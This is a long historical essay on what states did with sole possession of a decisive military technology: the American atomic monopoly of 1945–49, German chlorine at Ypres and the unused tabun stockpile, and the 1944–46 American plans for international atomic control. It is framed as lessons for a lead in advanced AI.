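# What states plan for when they alone hold a decisive military technology, and what the record suggests for a lead in advanced AI

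## What a technological monopoly is and what its holder must decide

A technological monopoly, in military affairs, is the sole possession of a working technology, either worldwide or within one region. The best-documented example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began with a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Germany alone used chlorine as a weapon in the spring of 1915, and it alone had nerve agents during the Second World War. The United States fielded missiles with several separately aimed warheads some years before the Soviet Union did. Outside experts widely believe that Israel is the only state in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, though Israel has never officially acknowledged having them.

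These episodes bear on a current argument about artificial intelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the forecast that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

### Monopoly, lead and decisive strategic advantage

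A lead is the time by which one side is ahead of the next. Every monopoly implies a lead, but its holder learns how long the lead was only when a rival catches up. A lead can also outlast a monopoly. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, according to a count the U.S. Department of Energy released in 1993. The Soviet Union was still years from matching those numbers.

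In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a much stronger notion, the decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. The advantage depends on the rivals of the time, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from any attack that others can make, then or later.

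In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but very probably no decisive strategic advantage. It had nine bombs, with an average yield of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Even if every bomber had got through, it could have destroyed only a handful of cities, and most of the Soviet army would have remained intact.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Both were speculating, but by the Department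 of Energy's count, the United States added only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, which would have been slow replenishment. That was a peacetime pace, and a government set on war would presumably have built bombs faster.

The exchange also shows why American restraint is weak evidence about American power, a difficulty that recurs in every case. An advantage is decisive if it would suffice for domination, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A government may hold back because it cannot win, because the odds look poor, or because it finds the act abhorrent. A third participant in the discussion made a similar point, that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with even chances of world hegemony and its own destruction.

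### The American monopoly in dates

The atomic monopoly lasted four years, one month and 13 days. The table lists the main events alongside the Department of Energy's yearly figures. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is that of a thousand tons.

| Year | US bombs | Combined yield (megatons) | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 16 July: Trinity, the first atomic test. 6 and 9 August: the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
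| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | June: Washington offers the United Nations a plan for international control. August: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act. |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 1 January: a civilian commission takes over the atomic programme from the Army. |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | June: the Soviet Union begins its blockade of Berlin. |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 29 August: first Soviet test. 23 September: Truman announces it. |

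The figure for 1945 plainly leaves out the three devices that the United States exploded that summer. Most of the stockpile's growth came late. The United States built 179 bombs for it in these five years, 166 of them in 1948 and 1949, and some of the 1949 bombs must have been built after the Soviet test. For roughly the first two and a half years of the monopoly, the yearly count never rose above 13.

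One reason lies in how the bombs worked. All of them were fission bombs, which release energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each split nucleus releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. Live Science's *Hydrogen Bomb vs. Atomic Bomb* gives yields of 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 20 for the Nagasaki bomb. The hard part was getting the material. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), separating uranium-235, the form of uranium that the Hiroshima bomb needed, took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the much more common uranium-238, so separating the two required enormous industrial plants. Plutonium, the other bomb material, was cheaper to obtain but required a harder bomb design. The United States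 therefore knew how to make a bomb years before it had many of them.

A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a second reaction in which light nuclei fuse, and the design has no theoretical upper limit on its power. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, the first test of such a device, on 1 November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. That explosion had about two and a half times the combined force of all 170 bombs in the American stockpile of 1949. Most popular images of nuclear war come from the thermonuclear age, and they make the monopoly of 1945 to 1949 look more overwhelming than it was.

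### Striking first and striking back

A government that expects to lose its monopoly may consider using force while it still can. *Striking First* (RAND Corporation, 2006) sets out a distinction that strategists make and politicians often blur, between pre-emptive and preventive attack. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to attack, and the study's standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state starts a preventive war when no attack is imminent but it expects its rival to grow stronger and prefers to fight sooner, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually condemns a preventive one, so governments have a motive to call preventive attacks pre-emptive. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for attacks on enemies who were not yet about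 to strike.

A monopoly almost by definition raises the question of preventive attack, since a rival that lacks the weapon cannot be about to use it. The RAND analysts cite American policy towards the emerging Soviet bomb as a case in which leaders faced an uncertain threat, saw at most a marginal gain in attacking, and turned to deterrence.

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Owning the bomb does not by itself provide it. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear. It has to:

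- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Wohlstetter was arguing against a common belief of the time. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, thought that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand an explosion unless they were inside its crater. He put the chance that any one of them would survive the attack at about one in a million. That figure rests on assumptions about Soviet missiles, and Wohlstetter called such matters "wildly uncertain", but his distinction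 between having weapons and being able to strike back with them does not depend on the exact figure.

Two dates therefore matter to the holder of a monopoly. The first is when the rival tests a working weapon, which ends the monopoly. The second, possibly years later, is when the rival becomes able to retaliate even after a surprise attack, which makes threatening it far more dangerous. In August 1949 the Soviet Union had reached only the first.

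### Five planning questions

Any government that is the only holder of a decisive military technology faces the same five decisions. It may make them deliberately or leave them to events and habit.

1. How long will the monopoly last? The holder knows its own programme well and its rival's poorly. Espionage makes the estimate worse, because a successful theft shortens the monopoly without the holder noticing. Ord describes the success of Soviet spying on the American and British bomb programmes as dramatic.

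2. What is the monopoly for? It might serve to win a war already under way, to deter an attack, to extract concessions, or to stop anyone else from getting the same weapon. A weapon can easily outlive its original purpose. Ord notes that the Manhattan Project worked to a strict timetable because it had to produce bombs before the war was over. Japan announced its surrender a month after the Trinity test, and the United States then owned a weapon designed for a war that had ended.

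3. Who controls it at home? Somebody has to hold the weapons, somebody has to have the authority to order their use, and these need not be the same people. The answer also settles whose monopoly it really is. KatjaGrace thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its early bombs, but added that any small group inside the country would have found it hard to do the same.

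4. Should the holder share it or trade it away? Allies may expect a share, particularly if they helped to build it. With rivals, the usual proposal is international control, which places the technology under a body that several states share and that has power to inspect or own the facilities. Any such bargain needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. It also has a closing date, since a rival has little reason to pay for something it will soon have anyway.

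5. What happens on the day a rival has it too? The holder could build more of the same weapon, move on to a more powerful one, negotiate, or settle down to mutual deterrence. Some of these take years to prepare, so a government that first considers them after the rival's test has already lost part of the choice.

Many of the holder's other decisions depend on how long its leaders expect the monopoly to last. If they expect twenty years, they can put off deciding whether to seek a bargain with the rival and leave their successors to deal with the rival's first test. If they expect four, delay is itself a decision, usually to continue whatever the armed services and weapons plants are already doing.

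### How far the cases can be trusted

A case is worth comparing if one state alone had a working technology that could plausibly have changed the outcome of a war or the balance between rivals, and if enough evidence survives to show what that state's government intended. Very few cases meet both conditions. The four named at the start differ in almost everything else. Germany was fighting for its survival, the American missiles improved on a weapon that both sides already had, and Israel's monopoly is regional and has lasted for decades. Four such cases are too few to support a statistical rule, but they can show that something is possible and so refute an argument that assumes it never happens.

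Even the atomic bomb offers less evidence about monopoly than its large literature suggests. Ord calls its development something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it and their failures can be compared. This makes it a good case for studying how states build such a weapon. But only one power succeeded before the war ended, so we have only one example of what a government does with a worldwide nuclear monopoly.

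Most of the records come from the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* (2015), no country had officially disclosed the current size of its nuclear arsenal until the United States did so in May 2010. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) has since released figures for 1945 to 2023, with a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967. Nothing comparable exists for Israel. Historians can therefore follow the options that American officials drafted, argued over and dropped, while for other governments they often know only what was finally done. As a result, American planning may look more hesitant than it was. Other governments may seem to have planned more purposefully than they did, or not to have planned at all when their plans are in closed archives.

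Monopolies that changed little are easy to forget, and some stayed secret while they lasted. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers worked out the essentials of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, and the earlier British work became public only long afterwards. Historians of strategy do not list it among the great military monopolies because so little followed from it. If many such cases are missing from the record, the known ones overstate how much sole possession of a technology usually matters.

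Ord advises treating the history of the atomic bomb as a rough guide to technologies such as AI, not an exact one. Writing in 2022, he pointed out that these technologies are not themselves weapons, that companies and perhaps open academic projects might build them instead of competing national programmes, and that the world was not on the brink of total war. He therefore hoped that an arms race would not follow. That hope has held up less well than his other points. In 2025, Amadori and colleagues quoted prominent American writers and executives who described AI as a contest that democracies had to win.

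## Germany's chemical weapons: chlorine in 1915 and nerve agents in the Second World War

In April 1915 the German army released chlorine on the Western Front without enough troops behind the gas to exploit a success. From 1942 Germany manufactured nerve agents, which no other country had, but never used them in battle. One possible reason is that an expert told Hitler the Allies probably knew about them too.

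### Chlorine at Ypres

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium faced each other from trenches that ordinary shells could not clear. Both sides tried irritant gases. The French had rifle grenades filled with one, and in January 1915 the Germans fired tear-gas shells at the Russians, with little effect because the cold kept the liquid from evaporating. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed chlorine, which can kill and, being heavier than air, sinks into trenches. According to *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017), Haber would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army needed to save ammunition. He therefore suggested releasing it from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

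Much of what historians know about German intentions comes from the German official history. *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007) is an edited English translation of part of it. The history's writers, who included former General Staff officers, defended the attack as legal, arguing that the Hague Declaration of 1899 banned only gas projectiles. They worked from army files that Allied bombing destroyed in 1945, so no other source can fully replace their account.

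In that account, General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, had two aims at Ypres. He was moving troops east for an offensive in Galicia, eleven divisions according to Robson, and wanted activity in the west to hide their departure. He also wanted to find out whether gas worked. He was not seeking a breakthrough. The army had abandoned a trial near Cologne in January because the chlorine was too dangerous, and the high command chose to test it in battle instead. It thought so little of gas that it refused to rely on it for the main offensive in Galicia.

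The army first planned the attack for early March, but the wind was wrong. Friedrich and James count seven abandoned attempts. On 21 April Falkenhayn told the Fourth Army to attack at the first opportunity and not to aim at a distant objective. The infantry had prepared to attack at dawn the next day, but the morning was calm, so they waited all day.

At six in the evening, German time, the gas troops opened 1,600 large cylinders and 4,130 small ones along about six kilometres of front, releasing some 150 tons of chlorine. A light northerly wind of about two metres per second carried the cloud towards two French divisions. The German infantry followed at 6.15, and by 6.40 one of its divisions had reached its objective, the high ground near Pilkem, unopposed. It stopped there because the divisions on either side had fallen behind. At the western end of the front the gas release had partly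 failed, and to the east, French and Canadian troops held the village of Langemarck until seven.

The army had calculated that it needed one large cylinder or two small ones for each metre of front. At that rate, the cylinders it opened would have covered less than four kilometres, which may help explain why the gas worked so unevenly.

Where the gas did work, the defence collapsed. History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915* gives the gap in the Allied line as 8,000 yards, just over seven kilometres. The Germans took about 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. Friedrich and James give reported losses of about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured from the gas. Some popular accounts give much higher death tolls. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915*, a web history, reports 5,000 deaths within ten minutes.

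### Why there were no reserves

The Fourth Army had only units of a single reserve division to send through the gap. Its former chief of staff, General Ilse, wrote in 1931 that it had asked for an extra division for this purpose and that Falkenhayn had refused. Falkenhayn was short of troops, doubted that the gas would succeed, and did not want a division to stand idle for weeks waiting for the wind. The official historians found no record of this exchange in their files and concluded that it had been verbal. The explanation therefore depends on Ilse's memory sixteen years later, although Falkenhayn admitted in his memoirs that the necessary reserves had not been ready.

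It is less certain that reserves would have changed much. Otto Lummitzsch, who had been adjutant to the commander of the gas troops, recalled in 1955 that sufficient reserves would have made a decisive advance possible. He had served with the new weapon and may well have overrated it. Darkness fell soon after the attack, and part of the front had not broken. An extra division might have captured the Ypres salient, the bulge in the Allied line around the town, but it seems much less likely that one division could have won the war in the west.

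The Germans could not repeat their first success with gas. When they released it again on 24 April, the Canadians held on with improvised protection and gave up only a little ground. According to the official history, simple masks had made the effect on the defenders negligible by 2 May, and in June the British issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods. General von Schubert, who commanded a corps in the battle, later wrote that gas had been effective only once, on 22 April north of Pilkem. The Allies held the salient, and by 9 May the Germans had lost more than 35,000 men in the attack.

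Germany remained the only user of lethal gas clouds for somewhat longer than the surprise lasted. According to Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, the Germans believed that the Allies lacked the chemical production capacity to retaliate. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German army commander, was more worried about retaliation because the prevailing wind blew from the west, towards the German trenches.

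The British replied with chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, 156 days after Ypres. They planned to release 150 tons from 5,500 cylinders, almost exactly what the Germans had used. The wind was too weak, and in the first three days their own gas injured 2,639 British soldiers and killed seven. The gas still helped two divisions to advance. Of about 220 gas cloud attacks between April 1915 and the end of the war, the British made 150 and the Germans, who invented the method, made 50.

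The German command's planning failure at Ypres was to use a new weapon before it was ready to exploit it. Refusing the extra division made sense if the gas was likely to fail. But testing the gas on the enemy gave away the surprise, and the command could have tried harder to find out at home whether it worked. The best defence of Falkenhayn is that the secret was already leaking. The Belgian General Staff had warned the French a few days earlier, and the British also knew of the preparations. Neither ally took the threat seriously enough, but they might have if he had waited another month for reserves.

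### Tabun, the first nerve agent

The second case, nerve agents, began by accident. On 23 December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for new pesticides at the German company I.G. Farben, was exposed to a spilled drop of a compound he had just made. His pupils shrank and he had trouble breathing. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 decree obliged the company to report the discovery to the War Office.

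The compound, which became known as tabun, was the first nerve agent. Nerve agents block an enzyme the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles. The muscles go into spasm and then fail, and the victim stops breathing. Two years later Schrader's team made sarin, which is more toxic.

Production of tabun began in 1942 at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) describes how the factory made the agent and filled shells with it, using camp prisoners who had too little protection and suffered severe injuries. Fatal accidents occurred even among the German workers.

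*Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* puts German wartime output at 12,000 tons or more of tabun, but only 60 tons of sarin. *Qualitative Analysis of Novel Flavonoid Adducts from Nerve Agent Tabun-Exposed Arabidopsis thaliana*, a paper on plant chemistry, mentions 10,000 to 30,000 tons of tabun in its introduction. Even 10,000 tons was a very large stock of a weapon that nobody else had. But it was small beside the more than 400,000 tons of all chemical agents that the major powers stored during the war, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*. Two-thirds of that total were blister agents such as mustard gas.

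### What Ambros told Hitler

Otto Ambros, a director of I.G. Farben, headed the industrial committee responsible for chemical weapons. As a defendant before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he described a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943. He said he had presented a table there comparing the General Staff's requirements with what the factories had made. For most types of gas, supplies were less than half of the requirement.

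Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of the gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said of tabun, "In this we have a monopoly in Germany." Ambros replied that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, because it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and sarin was in the patents. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon copy them and produce far more.

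Hitler was right that Germany alone had tabun. The entry *Tabun (nerve agent)* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates its discovery by the western Allies and the Soviet Union to after the war. Ambros had some reason to suspect foreign work in the field, since Britain had a related compound called DFP, which the chemist Bernard Saunders had synthesised and which researchers first described in 1941. But a published formula was poor evidence that anyone had recognised the compound as a weapon. Chemists first made TEPP, another compound of the same family, in 1854, but according to *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*, its toxicity went unnoticed until German scientists discovered it around 1940.

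Ambros reportedly also pointed out that Allied journals had published nothing on phosphorus insecticides since 1939. He took this as a sign of secret weapons research, but it could equally have meant that nobody was working on the subject or that wartime censorship covered chemistry in general.

His second argument, that the Allies would soon copy the gases, does not depend on the first. It assumes only that they could analyse an unexploded German shell and build factories. The British had taken 156 days to retaliate with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. Tabun would surely have taken longer because it was far harder to make, but a German planner in 1943 had no reason to expect the monopoly to last many years after Germany first used it.

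### Why Germany did not use its nerve agents

The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* notes that the Allies repeatedly used their chemical arsenal to deter Germany, and that they held more chemical weapons in total. Germany alone had the most lethal gas, but the Allies could have retaliated by dropping mustard gas on German cities. Hitler would therefore have had a reason for restraint even if he had been certain that the Allies had no tabun.

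Allied air superiority, particularly by 1944, made such an exchange look worse for Germany. German factories had filled bombs as well as artillery shells with tabun, but the air force could no longer deliver bombs on anything like the Allied scale. These military facts are undisputed, but how much they influenced Hitler is an inference.

Two other explanations are weaker. In the early years of the war, Germany was winning with fast armoured attacks, and gas would have contaminated ground that its own troops had to cross. That may explain why Germany did not use older gases in 1940, but Dyhernfurth began producing tabun only in 1942. Some writers think Hitler was put off chemical weapons by being gassed in the First World War. However, his government murdered millions of people with gas, and *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little solid evidence for the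 idea.

The remaining explanation, that German leaders mistakenly believed they had no monopoly, rests almost entirely on post-war testimony, while the other main explanations at least start from documented facts about stocks and aircraft. Schmaltz reports that German agencies and companies systematically destroyed their chemical warfare records from the autumn of 1944, and that officials gave orders orally to avoid leaving evidence. The surviving evidence is mostly the word of Ambros and of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who repeated the story in his memoirs. Both had an interest in appearing to have prevented a gas war. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's judgment lists Ambros as manager of eight major plants, including Buna-Auschwitz.

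Accounts of the conference also differ. The International Churchill Society (2022) describes a debate over using chemical weapons against the advancing Soviet army. Ambros described an hour-long discussion of gas supply, the last item on a longer agenda. He testified that Hitler had not seemed to want to use gas, although others around him did. He named the advocates as the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann and the labour leader Robert Ley, and said that he and Speer helped to defeat another such proposal in August 1944.

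History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports that the chemist Frank Dinan has gone further and claimed that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do. Ambros did overstate it, but there is little sign that he meant to. It would have been useful for him to tell the judges at Nuremberg that he had deliberately deceived Hitler, but he told them that his advice had been objective.

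### A monopoly that its holder did not recognise

If the testimony is broadly true, Germany could not plan for its nerve agent monopoly in 1943 because the government did not know it had one. At Ypres in 1915, by contrast, the command knew that it had something new and used it too soon. Germany also misjudged its enemies both times. Before Ypres it underestimated how quickly they could reply with gas, while in 1943 Ambros overestimated what they knew.

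The second mistake is easy to make because a rival with a secret programme may look much like a rival with none. A government can test its own weapon, but it cannot run a test to show that a rival lacks one. After 1945, American officials were confident that the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb, so they had the easier problem of estimating when it would get one.

Germany might have held back its nerve agents even with better intelligence. Knowing that the Allies had none would have removed the fear of Allied nerve agents, but Germany would still have been short of gas by its own General Staff's reckoning, and its cities would still have been open to Allied bombers carrying mustard gas. The strongest case for using tabun would have been in a sudden attack meant to end a campaign before the Allies could respond, but such an attack would have required the reserves and preparation that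 the army had lacked at Ypres.

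## The American offer of international control, 1944 to 1946

In June 1946, eleven months after the first atomic test, the United States proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous atomic plants, and promised to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union declined and kept building its own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises seven influential proposals from these years, the first made by a physicist a year before any atomic bomb existed.

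### Proposals before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project early and to start negotiating controls at once. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union might join in planning the controls if it was told early, but would probably start an arms race if it first learned of the bomb from its use. Bohr asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Disclosing the project would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already reporting on it. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he mainly left Roosevelt thinking he might be a security risk.

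That September Roosevelt and Churchill settled post-war atomic relations between their countries without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, complained to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the President had thought the matter "only part way through", as he recorded in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Five days later Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science with him, wrote to Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. They therefore advised that the United States share the science with everyone, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and support an international organisation with the right to inspect.

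Their forecast proved close. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty years.

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb and what should follow it. When it discussed the Soviet Union on 31 May, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested telling Moscow about the project in general terms, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked whether to invite two Soviet scientists to the first test. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, objected that Stalin would then ask for a partnership. The committee decided to push ahead with production and research while trying to improve relations. Three weeks later it advised Truman to tell Stalin about the weapon and say he hoped to discuss its control. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States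 had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, chaired by James Franck, had meanwhile written the Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945. They expected Soviet scientists to retrace the American work within a few years whatever the United States concealed. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They also outlined two forms of control, in which governments would either ration uranium mining or allow unlimited mining and keep exact accounts of where every pound went. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima without holding one first.

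### Stimson's direct offer

Stimson had wanted concessions in return for any sharing of atomic information. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam, which the State Department later published, he advised going slowly until the Soviet Union put a new constitution into effect. By September he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to change Soviet society and that trying would only cause resentment.

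Stimson set out his new proposal in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September. After talking to the British, the United States would approach Moscow directly. It would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use any bomb without the consent of the other two. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last, because Stimson thought the Soviets would not take a scheme seriously if many small countries had debated it.

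Stimson accepted that this might bring a Soviet bomb "a little sooner", but he thought it was riskier to negotiate about everything else with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He cared less about whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

The scheme gave nobody outside the Soviet Union a way to check whether Soviet laboratories had stopped work, and it would have left the American bombs under American control. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea ill thought-out for this reason.

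The cabinet discussed it on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. OSTI, an online history from the US Department of Energy, describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) suggest Stimson had more support than that. Six of those present agreed outright with him, three opposed him, and three wanted more time.

But they hardly discussed his proposal, and nobody in the notes mentions halting production or impounding bombs. Stimson opened by saying there was no secret to give away, because it would give itself away. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, answered that if the United States gave this away, it might as well share information on every other war gadget. Truman said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge. Newspapers then reported the meeting as a debate about a plan by Henry Wallace,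 the Commerce Secretary, to reveal the secret to Russia, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

Even Stimson's allies remembered his plan differently from how he wrote it. His successor, Robert Patterson, endorsed it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and noted that it did not involve revealing how to build the weapon. A month later he told Byrnes that the plan rested partly on a "right of visitation", which is not in Stimson's memorandum.

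### From direct talks to the United Nations

Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London that September expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. It did not, and he came home reluctant to use the bomb as a threat or to negotiate over it. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 10 October he told his colleagues the powers should work out a decent peace before discussing the bomb's future. At the same meeting James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, asked whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

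Byrnes's doubts about inspection were a better argument than his case for delay. Oppenheimer had told him that Truman should have approached Stalin a month earlier. According to the State Department's minutes for 23 October, Byrnes replied that American representatives could not move freely even in Romania and Bulgaria, and asked whether full inspection was possible in the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

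On 3 November, a week before talks with the British and Canadian prime ministers in Washington, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages. Countries would first open their basic research to foreign scientists. They would then exchange practical information while the United Nations built up an inspection system. In the last stage, all countries would use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs. Each stage would depend on the success of the one before. This was the first American plan to set out a sequence, and it moved the negotiations to the United Nations, where Stimson had not wanted them.

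Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, suggested that it keep making explosive material but store it in bars, and later invite international inspectors to confirm that it had not assembled the bars into bombs. This would have given the Soviet Union something early in the process, with the United States giving up only the ability to use that material without a period of preparation. Bush and Groves offered the idea tentatively, and later American plans did not include it.

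At the Moscow talks in December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Byrnes had left key passages about stages out of the American proposal, and Truman made him restore them.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal design

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of the hands of Congress. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, who had just over seven weeks to do it. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was the only member who had helped design the bomb. They produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the most detailed American plan of the period.

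The consultants first examined inspection, and concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it could not by itself police competition between nations for atomic capacity. Uranium mines, separation plants and reactors serve both power stations and bombs. If countries may legally run them, an inspector who finds one learns almost nothing and must still work out whether its owner is secretly diverting material. National rivalry makes this harder, since each government wants as much capacity as it can get and has reasons to hide some of it.

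They therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and production plants, and do its own research, including research on weapons so that nobody could overtake it. Countries would keep only the safer work, such as power plants and ordinary research, under licence and inspection. This would make inspection much easier, because any separation plant outside the Authority would be illegal and inspectors would no longer have to judge what it was for.

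This left the danger that a government would seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants proposed to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would gain a monopoly by seizing those within reach. A seizure would warn other countries at once, because the government would have to expel or overpower an international staff. The government would then need time to turn the material into weapons, and during that time the others could take over the plants on their own territory or go to war. The plan did not require them to do either, and the consultants deliberately said nothing about punishment.

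The plan's line between dangerous and safe activities depended heavily on the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured". The consultants thought that mixing in another isotope would leave the fuel useful for power but hard to make into a bomb, though they acknowledged that a country could reverse the process with a large effort. Groves and other critics attacked the idea as soon as the plan became public, and it has not worked in practice. Without denaturing, nationally controlled power plants would have been much more dangerous than the plan assumed.

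The consultants openly acknowledged that setting up the Authority meant handing it American knowledge and eventually American plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described this as a probable acceleration, "but only acceleration", of the rate at which the monopoly would disappear anyway. That description was reasonable if the monopoly would otherwise last four years, but much less reassuring if it would last twenty. The plan gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and it left open whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

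### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and by the time he addressed the new commission on 14 June 1946 he had changed it in several ways:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack.
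- The permanent members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union among them, would lose their veto over atomic matters.
- The Authority would own or manage only activities that could threaten world security, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies.
- A survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones, would come first.

The United States would eliminate its stockpile only after the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

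Baruch cared most about removing the veto, and several contemporaries thought he was wrong to. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act as they saw fit, including by going to war. Since no vote at the United Nations could stop them, removing the veto would have added little to enforcement, and it would have required the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Baruch could not easily drop the demand because he had told the American public that it was essential.

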